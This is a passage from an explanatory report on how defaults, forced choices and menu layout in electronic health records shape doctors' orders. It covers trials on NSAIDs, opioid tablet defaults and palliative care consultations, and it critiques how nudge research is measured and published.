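An unticked box is also a default, because no order is placed if the doctor does nothing. Forced active choice removes both the ticked and the unticked default. The literature review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* describes active choice as a prompt to decide with no option preselected, and in the forced version the doctor cannot continue without choosing.

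A forced choice makes the doctor consider the question at least briefly, but it adds work for every patient, even when the answer is obvious. It should help when doctors forget to order something they would want, but have little effect when they have already decided against it.

The best comparison comes from three hospitals at UCSF that wanted doctors to order more non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen, hoping to reduce opioid use. In an earlier trial, the hospitals required some doctors to actively choose whether to order NSAIDs when admitting a patient. Doctors ordered the drugs for 22% of patients whether or not they had to make this choice, so the requirement had no measurable effect.

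Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues (2023) tested a preticked order against a forced choice in *Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia*. They randomised more than 1,000 clinicians and followed 9,595 hospital encounters over a year. One group saw an NSAID already ticked and could untick it. The other had to select an NSAID or state that the patient had a condition that made the drug unsafe. By the end of the first full day in hospital, clinicians had ordered an NSAID in 43.0% of encounters with the preticked order and 36.3% with the forced choice.

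The difference of 6.7 points is far smaller than the 58 points for telemetry. Some of the gap probably reflects the study designs, since randomisation in the NSAID trial removed other influences that may have inflated the telemetry figure. The comparison screens also differed. Doctors who removed the telemetry tick only had to forgo monitoring, whereas the forced choice showed every doctor the NSAID option and required a stated contraindication to decline it. An ordinary unticked box might have produced fewer NSAID orders and so a larger difference. Doctors probably also have firmer views on NSAIDs, which can damage the kidneys and cause bleeding, than on whether to monitor a fairly stable patient.

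In the trial, preticking the NSAID order raised ordering by about 7 percentage points among patients with a recorded contraindication and about 6 points among the rest, compared with the forced choice. Among patients with a contraindication, clinicians ordered an NSAID in 335 of 1,346 encounters (25%) with the preticked order and 214 of 1,191 (18%) with the forced choice. Among patients without one, the rates were 49% and 43%. Orders despite a contraindication occurred in 6.4% of all encounters with the preticked order and 4.9% with the forced choice.

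The nearly equal rise suggests that the preselected tick did not increase orders by giving doctors better reasons to prescribe, even though text directly below the order listed the main contraindications. Some orders for patients with contraindications may still have been justified, since doctors sometimes accept a risk for better pain relief, and clinicians facing a forced choice also ordered NSAIDs for 18% of such patients. But a tick that appeared for every patient gave doctors no obvious reason to change that judgment. After the trial, UCSF changed the screen so that the box starts empty for any patient whose record shows a contraindication.

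### When following a default is reasonable

Doctors who follow defaults are often being sensible rather than careless, because nobody can reconsider every setting on every screen. Suppose *p* is the probability that a default is wrong for the patient, *L* is the loss if it stands uncorrected, and *c* is the time and effort of checking it, measured on the same scale as *L*. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making only when *pL* is greater than *c*.

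If a default meal order is wrong for one patient in 50 and a nurse needs ten minutes to correct each error later, accepting the default unchecked takes an average of 12 seconds per order. A 20-second check would therefore take more time than it saves. A wrong drug dose that could cause a seizure is serious enough to make checking worthwhile even if the default is almost always right.

How likely a default is to be right depends on who set it and which patients they had in mind. If pharmacists and specialists chose it for patients like this one and keep it up to date, it may well be right more often than a tired resident's own choice. A doctor who follows it is then using colleagues' knowledge with very little effort. A default effect alone therefore doesn't prove bias. If a preselected option is evidence of what informed colleagues recommend, a doctor who sees it has more information than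 one who doesn't, and the two can reasonably make different decisions.

The telemetry residents had some reason to trust the order set, because their hospital had customised it for their service. They could also have taken the removal of the tick as a sign that the hospital no longer recommended routine monitoring. Still, ordering rates of 79% and 21% can't both be right for the same kind of patient. Even if every resident reasoned well, many patients got the wrong order under one setting or the other, and whoever chose the setting is largely responsible.

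A default is a poor guide when nobody with relevant knowledge chose it for the kind of patient being treated. Grouse, Waung and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral “nudges” in the electronic health record to reduce waste and misuse*, describe an example at UCSF involving benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Doctors often prescribe one or two tablets to patients who are anxious about a scan or procedure, but the order screen preset a quantity meant for patients who take these drugs regularly for a chronic condition. Doctors prescribed far more tablets than the anxious patients needed, which harmed some of them.

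UCSF added a separate sedative order for scans and procedures, which defaulted to two low-dose tablets of lorazepam, a benzodiazepine, with no refills. Before the change, 12.9% of benzodiazepine orders for this purpose were for two or fewer such tablets, compared with 22.2% afterwards. In the time series, the share rose by 3.3 percentage points immediately and then by about 2.2 points a month.

The new default only affected doctors who noticed the new entry and picked it, because the old order was still available. The gradual rise fits doctors slowly discovering the new entry. The outcome measure also counted two tablets of another sedative, such as diazepam, as a failure, although Grouse and colleagues accept that this could be appropriate. The share of suitable prescriptions was therefore probably higher than 22%.

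### Harm reports from Pennsylvania

Incident reports show how wrong defaults reach patients. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority analysts searched 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013 for the word "default" and confirmed that 324 of the 487 matches concerned software defaults. Those 324 reports rarely involved harm. The search missed any report that described such an error without the word "default", and a doctor who never noticed the default probably wouldn't use the word.

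Four of the reports described temporary harm. One patient received too much muscle relaxant because someone accepted a default dose that was higher than intended. Another received an extra dose of morphine because the default time came too soon after the previous dose. These are ordinary default effects, since someone could have changed the value before completing the order but didn't.

The other two cases went wrong after someone had placed the order. In one, a default stop time automatically cancelled a patient's antibiotic, and the patient's temperature spiked. In the other, an order for an antidiuretic drug, which makes the body retain water, carried a default note to give it "per respiratory therapy". Nurses wrongly believed that the respiratory therapists were giving the drug, so they did not give it, and the patient's sodium level kept rising. Asking doctors to think harder about defaults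 while ordering would do little about a stop time that takes effect days later.

The analysts could identify the source of the wrong information in 168 reports. In 128 of these, someone had failed to change a default value. In 19, the software had overwritten a value the user entered, which is a software fault rather than a default effect. In another 16, the user had left a field incomplete and the software had filled it in. Nine reports in the whole collection described defaults that no longer matched current practice. A default that experts set carefully can become wrong as practice changes, and doctors who learned to trust it may have no sign that it is out of date.

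The Authority also advised hospitals to check whether staff can tell values a person typed from values the software supplied. If they can't, a nurse or pharmacist who sees an unusual dose may assume that a doctor chose it when the software filled it in.

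## When a default changes the order but not the care

Removing the default tick from the telemetry box cut orders by 58 percentage points, but patients' care may have changed by far less. A new default can affect three things that are easy to confuse: the order itself, such as a request for heart monitoring; whether the decision was appropriate, given what the doctor could know about the patient; and the patient's health.

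Orders are easy to count because the software records every one. Judging whether an order was appropriate requires comparing it with the patient's condition and a clinical standard. Measuring health outcomes requires follow-up and usually many more patients.

A default's effect on health is roughly the share of patients whose order changes multiplied by the average effect of the order on those patients. Suppose telemetry would catch a dangerous heart rhythm in time for one in 500 of the patients who no longer get it once it isn't ticked by default. A 58-percentage-point drop in orders would then cause 1.16 extra bad outcomes per 1,000 admissions. The telemetry study, with 1,163 patients, was too small to detect this harm or a benefit of similar size from fewer unnecessary tests.

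The patients whose orders change with the default are also unusual. Doctors will probably still order monitoring for the patients who worry them most, whether or not the box is pre-ticked. Those who are monitored only because the box was pre-ticked probably have less to gain, so monitoring that works well on average may do little for them.

### Six randomised trials on overuse

A systematic review published in *BMJ Quality and Safety* in July 2025 found only six randomised trials of defaults meant to reduce unnecessary tests and treatments. The trials ranged from 767 to 21,331 patients or encounters. Their results were inconsistent, and the evidence was mostly of low certainty.

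The clearest result came from a trial in palliative radiotherapy, which relieves the symptoms of cancer rather than trying to cure it. Clinics take images to check that the patient is correctly positioned, but palliative treatment often doesn't need them every day. The review concluded that a lower default frequency probably reduces unnecessary imaging substantially. Because the outcome was unnecessary imaging rather than all imaging, the result reflects whether the orders were appropriate as well as how many there were. It does not show that patients felt better or lived longer, and there is little reason to expect skipping an unneeded scan to have that effect. The likely benefits are less time on the treatment table and a little less radiation.

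The review was inconclusive on whether defaults helped with two other targets, antibiotics for sepsis patients whose treatment could safely have been reduced and high-risk medicines for older patients. For the older patients, the intervention lowered the default dose.

The review could pool results only for opioids. Across three trials with 18,186 encounters, a default of 10 tablets lowered the share of prescriptions for large packs by 14.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 51.4-point reduction to a 22.9-point increase. That range is compatible with a very large benefit, no effect or substantial harm. It is so wide mainly because there were only three trials and their results differed. A single trial of that many independent patients, split evenly between two groups, would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

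### How a low default can increase prescribing

According to the review, lowering the default quantity of opioids increased overuse in one case, probably the comparison in Montoy's Californian trial where doctors prescribed more tablets when the default was lower. That result may be due to chance, but a default can also raise quantities through a simple mechanism.

Suppose doctors prescribe an average of *μ* tablets without a default, and a share *a* of them, chosen at random, accept a default of *D* tablets. The new average is *μ* + *a*(*D* − *μ*), so it falls only if the default is below the old average. If doctors previously prescribed 15 tablets on average and a fifth of them accept a default of 10, the average falls to 14. If they prescribed 8, the same default raises the average to 8.4.

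Even when the average falls, some patients may get more. A patient who would have received 5 tablets gets 10 if the doctor accepts the default, and cutting someone else's prescription from 30 tablets to 10 doesn't undo that increase. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reports that the average number of tablets per prescription did not change significantly in Delgado's two emergency departments after the 10-tablet default came in.

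Social Work Today quotes researchers who recommend setting the default at the lowest quantity doctors prescribed before the change. This can't increase any prescription, but it may leave some patients with too little pain relief.

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) tested for this problem in the largest of the opioid trials, *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, which randomised 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx, New York. Half the sites got a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions, while the others kept their existing settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank field. The new default raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2), and the effect did not fade over 18 months.

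In the 30 days after the prescription, patients at sites with the new default were no more likely to need another opioid prescription, visit a clinic or emergency department, or be hospitalized. They received 2.7 fewer tablets in total, but the fall in total opioid dose was not statistically significant.

These averages may hide a problem for patients on stronger drugs. In an exploratory analysis by Bachhuber and colleagues, the default's effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 points higher for patients prescribed the most tightly controlled of these opioids than for patients prescribed the others, and its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. Perhaps 10 tablets were too few for people in severe pain, but the trial did not measure pain, and exploratory subgroup comparisons can easily produce chance results. The trial also can't show how many of the smaller prescriptions were appropriate,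 since that depends on how many tablets each patient needed.

### Palliative care by default

A default can also change the care patients receive without changing the main outcome researchers hoped to improve. Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) studied people aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. Palliative care specialists help such patients with symptoms and with decisions about treatment. At first, doctors in the study's 11 American hospitals had to request a consultation. The hospitals then switched, at randomly assigned times, to a system that ordered one automatically. According to the PAIR Center's *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services (REDAPS)*, doctors received an alert about the order and had up to 24 hours to cancel it. Patients and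 families could also decline.

The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. With the default order, 43.9% received a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and consultations happened about 1.2 days earlier. Even so, more than half of the patients in the default group never saw a specialist. Penn Medicine suggests that one reason is limited staffing, which a default order can't fix.

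The main outcome, length of stay, did not change significantly. The median was 0.5% shorter with the default order, with a confidence interval from 3.5% shorter to 2.5% longer. Courtright and colleagues counted patients who died as having the longest stays, because an early death would otherwise have counted as a good outcome. In hospital, 4.7% of patients died with the default and 4.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment.

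Penn Medicine reports that the median stay was 9.6% shorter among patients who received a consultation only because of the default. This figure comes from a statistical model, because nobody knows which patients would have received a consultation anyway. If about 27% of patients had stays 9.6% shorter and the rest were unaffected, the average would fall by about 2.6%, which the trial's overall result doesn't rule out. But the observed fall of 0.5% implies a reduction of only about 2% for those patients. This arithmetic is rough because the trial compared medians, but it is a reason to treat the 9.6% figure with caution.

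The default did affect end-of-life decisions. The odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order were 40% higher, and the odds of discharge to a hospice were 30% higher. These changes are good if they match what patients wanted, but these figures can't show how often they did. A patient who would refuse resuscitation benefits from having that on record, while one who wants it could be harmed by the order.

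Length of stay is also a poor measure of health. A patient who is in less pain, or understands their illness better, may stay just as long. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the extra consultations improved patients' lives.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, found a similar rise in consultations among 562 outpatients with advanced cancer whom an algorithm had selected. With default orders, 44% received a palliative consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. Chemotherapy and other systemic treatment near the end of life fell from 16% to 6%. Doctors who opted out had to give a reason, so the default may not explain the whole effect. Less treatment in the last days of life often indicates better care, because such treatment can cause suffering with little chance of benefit, but it doesn't measure how patients felt.

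Documentation rates are an even less direct measure of patients' health. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a meta-analysis, found that nudges multiplied the odds of a documented conversation about a patient's goals by 3.3, though bias in the studies may have inflated the figure. If doctors previously documented such conversations for 20% of patients, that would raise the share to about 45%. But doctors can document a hurried conversation or have a good one without recording it.

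The absence of harm is also little evidence of benefit. In UCSF's trial of a preticked order for NSAIDs, prescribing rose without an increase in drug-related adverse events. This is reassuring about safety, but it doesn't show that patients had less pain.

### Why a review of hospital nudges found so much success

The evidence looks much more favorable in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, which covered 24 nudges in 18 hospital studies. It counted 19 nudges (79.2%) as improving care, including all nine that changed a default. One of those nine was the change in tablet defaults that left the average prescription size unchanged.

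Most of the outcomes measured were orders. In one study, a new default raised the rate of orders for measuring asthma patients' breathing from 18.8% to 55.9%. That may well be better care, but an order alone doesn't show that anyone used the result. Another hospital reversed a change after deciding that it had probably raised test ordering to an inappropriate level.

A few studies came closer to measuring whether care was appropriate. In one, a laboratory stopped routinely reporting urine cultures for patients without catheters. Antibiotic treatment of patients who had bacteria in their urine but no symptoms fell by 36 percentage points. These patients usually don't need antibiotics, so this fall is much better evidence of improved decisions than a fall in total antibiotic orders would be.

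Only one of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and it found no overall change. Doctors in that trial who were shown the cost of laboratory tests ordered fewer in intensive care but more elsewhere. Seven studies compared the periods before and after a change, and the rest used interrupted time series or comparison groups. The review rated only one study at low risk of bias. Leaving out the high-risk studies raised the success rate to 92.9%, so they don't account for the favourable result, but most of the remaining studies weren't randomised.

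The Bronx trial shows how far a before-and-after comparison can mislead. At sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose 15.8 points, from 38.3% to 54.1%. The share also rose at sites that kept their old settings, from 28.4% to 36.0%, presumably as part of the national decline in opioid prescribing. The adjusted effect of the default was 7.6 points, less than half the increase at the sites that had it.

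The average number of tablets could have misled researchers even more. It fell from 32.2 to 25.3 at sites with the new default, but it fell further at the other sites, from 45.1 to 34.7. Bachhuber and colleagues estimate that the default reduced the average prescription by 2.1 tablets, but that reduction appears only after they adjusted for differences between the sites, prescribers and patients.

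Selective publication can exaggerate effects even when every study is sound. Suppose a nudge raises the use of a treatment by 2 percentage points, and many hospitals test it in studies with a standard error of 3 points. A result must reach about 5.9 points to be statistically significant. If only the significant improvements appear in journals, the average published effect will be about 7.3 points, more than three times the true effect. Hospitals may be especially prone to this, because a team that changes a default and sees no effect has little reason to write it up.

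The way reviews count successes adds to the problem. *Systematic review of clinician-directed nudges in healthcare contexts* (Last, Buttenheim and colleagues) covered 39 studies, 59% of them before-and-after comparisons and 36% randomised trials. It classed a type of nudge as effective if more than half of its tests were statistically significant. This method gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a large one, and it can't account for unpublished failures.

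Randomised trials of clinician nudges show more moderate results. Yoong, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers’ implementation of evidence-based guidelines*, examined 57 outcomes from 42 trials. The effect went in the intended direction for 86% of the outcomes, and 53% of those effects were statistically significant, so about 46% of all outcomes showed a significant improvement. If nudges did nothing and researchers published everything, about half the outcomes would go in the intended direction and only 2.5% would show a significant improvement. Some of these nudges therefore almost certainly worked, but a typical trial was much less likely to show a clear success than 79.2% suggests. Many of the trials also combined nudges with other measures.

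The two reviews of electronic records also covered different kinds of intervention. The 2025 review included only attempts to reduce overuse, while the more favourable one included many attempts to add something, such as a vaccine or a test. *The role of behavioural economics in medical decision-making for patients and providers* found that nudges to reduce clinicians' undesirable behaviour were the most common kind and the least successful. Reminding doctors of something they forgot may be easier than stopping them from doing something they think is useful.

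Counting orders can also make a failed attempt to reduce overuse look successful, because doctors may substitute another treatment. In The Medical Republic's *‘Nudge’ tactics not always useful*, Gemma Altinger, a health researcher at the University of Sydney, describes a campaign that reduced opioid prescriptions while doctors prescribed more gabapentinoids, another group of drugs used for pain. She says she has seen no study that measured whether a test or treatment was appropriate for the individual patient.

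Altinger led a trial of posters and pop-up alerts in eight Australian emergency departments, reported in *Behavioural nudges to reduce low-value care for low back pain* (2026). Unnecessary imaging stayed roughly the same, and opioid prescribing at discharge was slightly higher during the intervention. Fewer than half of the clinicians who received the alert remembered seeing it. The trial is a reason for caution about nudges in general, but it did not test defaults, so it isn't evidence against preselected orders.

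### The dispute over the average nudge

Researchers outside medicine have argued about the same problems on a larger scale. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 estimates of nudge effects and reported an average of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. An effect of this size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about two-thirds.

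Several groups replied that selective publication had inflated this average. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found that in most subject areas the published effects stopped abruptly at or just below zero, as one would expect if researchers had not published unfavourable results. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.06 and 0.08. Maier and colleagues used another method and got 0.04.

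The corrections also have problems. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* notes that 91% of the published estimates were positive. The near-zero averages come from models based on the assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies that many negative results are missing. But most nudges may instead have small positive effects, and a few may have large ones. The published estimates alone are not enough to tell which is right.

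Replication Index also calculates that, under one of the critics' own models, the true effects above zero average *d* = 0.44. But the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 averages about 0.40, even though nudges would then backfire as often as they worked. A hospital choosing a new screen doesn't know in advance whether the effect will be positive, so it can't use an average of only the positive effects to predict its own result.

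Government records avoid much of this problem because they include unpublished trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) covers every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised uptake by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 trials from academic journals. The published trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, could account for the whole gap, though the two groups also tested somewhat different nudges.

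These government figures don't apply to defaults. Most of the trials tested letters and emails, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes of default from the main comparison. They expect defaults to have larger effects, and Szaszi and colleagues also exempt defaults from their scepticism. Both groups cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, but selective publication could have inflated its average of 27 points too. Selective publication is a much less plausible explanation for the rise in palliative consultations, because that trial was randomised, had over 24,000 patients in its main analysis, and estimated the effect precisely.

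Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, reject both the original average and the corrected ones because the studies are too different to combine. One of the largest effects in the collection came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more. The scientist who ran that study said it had not involved a nudge. Averaging its result with that of a study that moved vegetarian dishes to a separate section of a menu gives a number that predicts neither result. They also consider an average of zero implausible, because defaults and other changes that make an option easier clearly have large effects.

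Their objection is convincing for anyone designing an order screen. Altinger likewise concludes in *Evidence for Behavioural Nudge Interventions to Reduce Low-Value Care* that results depend heavily on the type of nudge, the behaviour it targets and the clinical setting. A hospital considering a 10-tablet default would learn far more from the Bronx trial than from any value of *d*. It would still need to check how many tablets its own doctors prescribe now, and whether patients who receive fewer have their pain under control.

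## The number, grouping and order of options on the screen

Even when nothing is preselected, the number of options on a menu, their grouping and which one comes first can change what doctors order. These effects differ from default effects because no treatment goes ahead until the doctor picks one. Rearranging the same drugs also gives doctors no new facts about the patient or the drugs, though they may read the new arrangement as a recommendation. Adding an option is harder to separate from giving information, because a longer list can remind doctors of a drug they had forgotten.

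### A second drug and the status quo

In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (1995), Redelmeier and Shafir mailed written cases to doctors. One case asked 287 family physicians in Ontario whether they would start a new drug for a patient with osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain. A random half could prescribe only one drug, while the others could choose between two similar ones. According to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, 72% of doctors offered one drug prescribed it, but only 53% of those offered two prescribed either.

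This is odd because a doctor who prefers drug A to no drug should still prefer it when drug B is also available. She might switch to B, but B gives her no obvious reason to prescribe nothing. In general, adding an option *y* to a menu *M* should not make any existing option *x* more popular:

P(*x* chosen from *M* plus *y*) ≤ P(*x* chosen from *M*)

Redelmeier and Shafir argue that some doctors choose neither of two similar drugs because choosing between them is hard. They found the same pattern among Ontario legislators, who were more likely to keep every hospital open when they had two candidates for closure instead of one. They described such effects in medicine as "often mild and by no means rampant".

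The paper has been influential, with 622 citations by the count in Collins's *More options, more action* (2025). But Roswarski repeated the hip case in a survey of 190 physicians, reported in *Human decision-making in medicine*, and found them about as likely to prescribe when offered two drugs as when offered one. Their answers did vary with how much time they spent supervising medical students. A later paper by Roswarski and Murray suggested that teaching may protect doctors from the bias, but the only evidence for this is a comparison of subgroups.

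### The 2025 trial

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite of the 1995 study. The researchers recruited 402 American primary care physicians through an online panel and asked each to choose a plan for the patients in two written cases. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw one alternative to the current plan in each case, and the rest saw two or more.

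The first case was an updated version of the hip patient. The current plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and the alternative was to also start a new NSAID. Doctors added an NSAID 57.5% of the time when the menu showed one and 67.8% when it showed two. In the second case, a patient with chronic back pain asked for another three-day supply of the opioid oxycodone, and an alert suggested an NSAID instead. The share of doctors who switched was 30.5% when the alert listed one NSAID and 56.4% when it listed two, three or four.

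Across both cases, doctors chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when one was offered and 62.1% when two or more were offered (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). Offering more than two made no visible difference in the opioid case, where 55.2% of doctors switched with two NSAIDs on offer, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. But only 67 or 68 doctors saw each of these versions, so the comparison between two and four has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

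The trial's two groups also differed in their share of women, who made up 58% of the doctors who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw more. Random assignment would produce a gap this large in a given characteristic less than once in a thousand trials. Sex alone can't explain the result, because even if every man and no woman had chosen an alternative, the difference would have been about 16 points instead of 18. But the imbalance makes it less certain that the groups were alike in ways nobody recorded.

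### What could explain the reversal

Altinger and colleagues misreport the 1995 result, giving 47% and 28% as the shares of doctors who chose an alternative. The correct figures also differ by 19 points in the same direction, so the error doesn't explain the disagreement.

Careless clicking might explain these increases, because someone who picks at random is more likely to choose an alternative when the menu lists more of them. But it can't fully explain the opioid result. Doctors clicking at random would pick a single NSAID half the time, so if only 30.5% of doctors picked it, at most 61% can have been clicking at random. With that many random clickers, listing two, three or four NSAIDs instead of one would raise the share choosing any NSAID by about 15 points, but the actual rise was 26. In the hip case the rise was only 10 points, which careless clicking could fully explain if about six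 in ten doctors had answered at random. That seems unlikely, since the trial excluded 49 people who answered too quickly or failed attention checks.

A more ordinary explanation is that a longer list is more likely to include an NSAID that a doctor is happy to prescribe. The extra switching would then neither reflect a bias nor correct one. Altinger and colleagues drew the NSAIDs at random from a larger set, which they argue minimises the influence of doctors' preferences. This does balance preferences between the groups, but two drugs can still suit more doctors than one. If each NSAID suited 30.5% of doctors independently, 52% would find at least one of two suitable, close to the 55% observed. With four the figure would be 77%, which is far too high, so this explanation also requires that many doctors wanted the opioid whatever the alert offered.

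The design of the cases may also matter. Altinger and colleagues point out that every option in the 1995 case included a referral for surgery, which could have confounded the result. But their own hip case also included the referral in every option, and doctors still didn't fall back on the current plan. The wording is a better explanation. The 2025 cases specified each drug's dose, frequency and route, and included instructions to assume equal costs and no single right answer. If difficulty led doctors to choose the status quo in 1995, these details may have removed much of that difficulty. No experiment has yet varied both the wording and the number of drugs, so this remains a guess.

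A small study of real orders matches neither result. *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set on Prescribing* (Muniga, Walroth and Washburn, 2020) examined an intensive care unit whose order set had offered only proton-pump inhibitors to prevent stress ulcers, until the hospital added a second class of drug. Before the change, 45 of 100 patients were prescribed a proton-pump inhibitor. Afterwards, 25 of 100 were prescribed one and 20 were prescribed the new class. If no patient got both, the new class replaced some of the proton-pump inhibitors without changing how many patients got a drug. With so few patients, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the study would probably have detected a fall as large as the one in 1995 but might have missed a rise like the one in the 2025 hip case.

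### Grouping drugs into lines

Changing the grouping is a cleaner test of layout than adding a drug, because the options stay the same. Altinger and colleagues cite a vignette study by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in which 84 primary care clinicians around Chicago chose treatments for seven patients with respiratory infections. For patients who didn't need antibiotics, one version of the menu listed over-the-counter remedies separately and grouped the prescription drugs together, while the other did the reverse. For patients who did need antibiotics, the menu listed either the narrow-spectrum or the broad-spectrum drugs separately and grouped the other kind together. Broad-spectrum antibiotics act on more kinds of bacteria, so doctors try to reserve them for when they are needed.

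Clinicians chose the more aggressive treatments 11.5 percentage points less often when the menu grouped them together than when it listed them separately. The 95% confidence interval was 2.9 to 20.1 points, so the effect could be small or large.

The proposed explanation is that people tend to spread their choices over the groups they see. Suppose a menu lists four over-the-counter remedies separately and puts four prescription drugs on one line. Prescriptions then take up one line in five. With the reverse arrangement, they take up four in five. A doctor who picked a line at random would prescribe 20% of the time with the first menu and 80% with the second. Real doctors also consider the patient. If the layout has a weight of *w* in the decision and the doctor's judgment has the rest, the difference between the menus is 60*w* points. A weight of only one-fifth would produce a 12-point difference,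 about what Tannenbaum and colleagues found.

As with defaults, this tendency isn't always an error, because a doctor may reasonably assume that common or recommended treatments get their own lines. But at least one layout in each pair must mislead doctors who rely on it.

The same mechanism could help explain the 2025 opioid case, where each extra NSAID took up more of the menu, and Altinger and colleagues suggest something similar. If so, switching should have been more common with four NSAIDs than with two, but the trial didn't find that.

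### First place in the list

Alphabetical order can put the wrong entry first. At UCSF, doctors who wanted a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis sometimes ordered a scan of the abdomen alone, which came earlier in the alphabet. Grouse and colleagues report that the hospital moved the combined scan to the top by adding a space before the slash in "CT abdomen/pelvis". The share of correct orders rose from 89% to 95%, with an immediate jump of 4 to 5 percentage points in the time series. The change took about three hours of staff time.

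The wrong orders were mostly slips. The study counted an order as wrong only if it later had to be changed to an abdomen-and-pelvis scan, so the new position helped doctors order the scan they needed in the first place. The study doesn't show that position can change a choice doctors have thought through. Grouse and colleagues also couldn't check whether some patients now had their pelvis scanned unnecessarily.

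Position may also matter when doctors hardly care which option they get. G2 Intelligence's *Utilization Trends* (2018) describes an emergency department at the Cleveland Clinic where the search results for a blood count began with a more expensive version that counts each type of white cell separately. This version made up as many as 98% of the department's blood counts, compared with 53% among inpatients, although the extra detail seldom affected decisions. Teaching staff about the problem had little effect, but orders for the plain count increased sharply after the clinic listed it first.

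Listing an option first doesn't always lead clinicians to order it more. The intensive care unit that Muniga and colleagues studied also moved lactated Ringer's, an intravenous fluid, above normal saline in its order set. Orders for lactated Ringer's then fell from 17 patients in 100 to 4, while orders for saline fell from 18 to 9. Patients in the second period seem to have needed less fluid, which could explain why orders for both fell. But among patients who got one of the two fluids, the share on lactated Ringer's also fell, from 17 of 35 to 4 of 13. Many patients in the second period had probably started on saline in the emergency department, which could explain that drop. These numbers are too small to show that the move reduced orders for lactated Ringer's, but they suggest that being first on the list matters little when another department has already chosen the fluid.

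Leaving an item off a short list can have a much larger effect than moving it down. *The effect of a test ordering software intervention* (Martins, Teixeira and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in Portugal that randomised nine computer servers supplying ordering software to 117 family physicians. On five of the servers, the researchers removed five tests from a shortcut menu, though doctors could still find each test by typing its name. Orders for these tests fell from 31.3 to 13.9 per 100 consultations on those servers, and from 33.8 to 30.8 on the unchanged ones.

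The new software also marked some tests with coloured dots to show whether guidelines recommended them, but extra effort is a more likely cause of most of the fall. Doctors could order everything on the old menu with one double-click on its title, but they had to search separately for a removed test. The dots can't explain most of the fall because the three tests that fell most had none. Electrocardiograms, which had a red dot advising against routine use, fell only from 6.4 to 5.4 per 100.

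Adding tests to the menu had much less effect. Of the five tests that Martins and colleagues added, only the stool test for hidden blood was ordered significantly more often, rising from 4.9 to 6.3 orders per 100 consultations. Doctors may have been ordering the old tests because it was convenient, but listing mammograms on the menu gave them little reason to order one for someone who didn't need it.

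### From written cases to a busy clinic

Doctors can take their time over a written case, but time pressure may change how a menu affects them. In *The Impact of Choice Architecture on Sepsis Fluid Resuscitation Decisions*, Mansoori, Clark and colleagues (2022) asked physicians at two Colorado hospitals how much fluid to give a patient with septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. One group chose from six options with no time limit, another had ten seconds to choose from the same six, and a third chose from 25 options with no time limit.

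The typical doctor took 28 seconds to choose from six options and 57 seconds to choose from 25. Fewer doctors chose a volume below the guideline's recommendation when the menu was longer, contrary to what the 1995 study might suggest. More doctors chose too little fluid under the ten-second limit, although nearly 89% of all the doctors could correctly identify the guideline. The longer menu may have helped by making doctors think for longer, but the result could also depend on which volumes it added.

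The published relative risks, 2.07 for the time limit and 0.75 for the longer menu, compare how fast inadequate answers accumulated. The first figure therefore doesn't mean that the time limit doubled the share of doctors who chose too little fluid. Mansoori and colleagues also counted a missed deadline as an inadequate answer, but a doctor at the bedside would still have to order something.

It is hard to predict how a full waiting room would change the effects of grouping or extra alternatives. A hurried doctor might rely more on the layout, or might ignore it and type the name of her usual drug. The 2025 trial can't settle this because it excluded the fastest answers. This was a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some who were deciding at the speed of an ordinary clinic.

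Little is known about how repeated use changes these effects. A doctor meets a written case once but may use the same order set every day, until she clicks by habit without reading the list. Rearranging the options at that point could have no effect, or could cause errors because the usual drug is no longer where she expects it. Studies of health record systems in everyday use have seldom lasted long enough to find out. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* found five tests of adding or removing options on hospital screens, and none of them followed doctors for more than four months.

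## Anchoring: how early information holds later judgment

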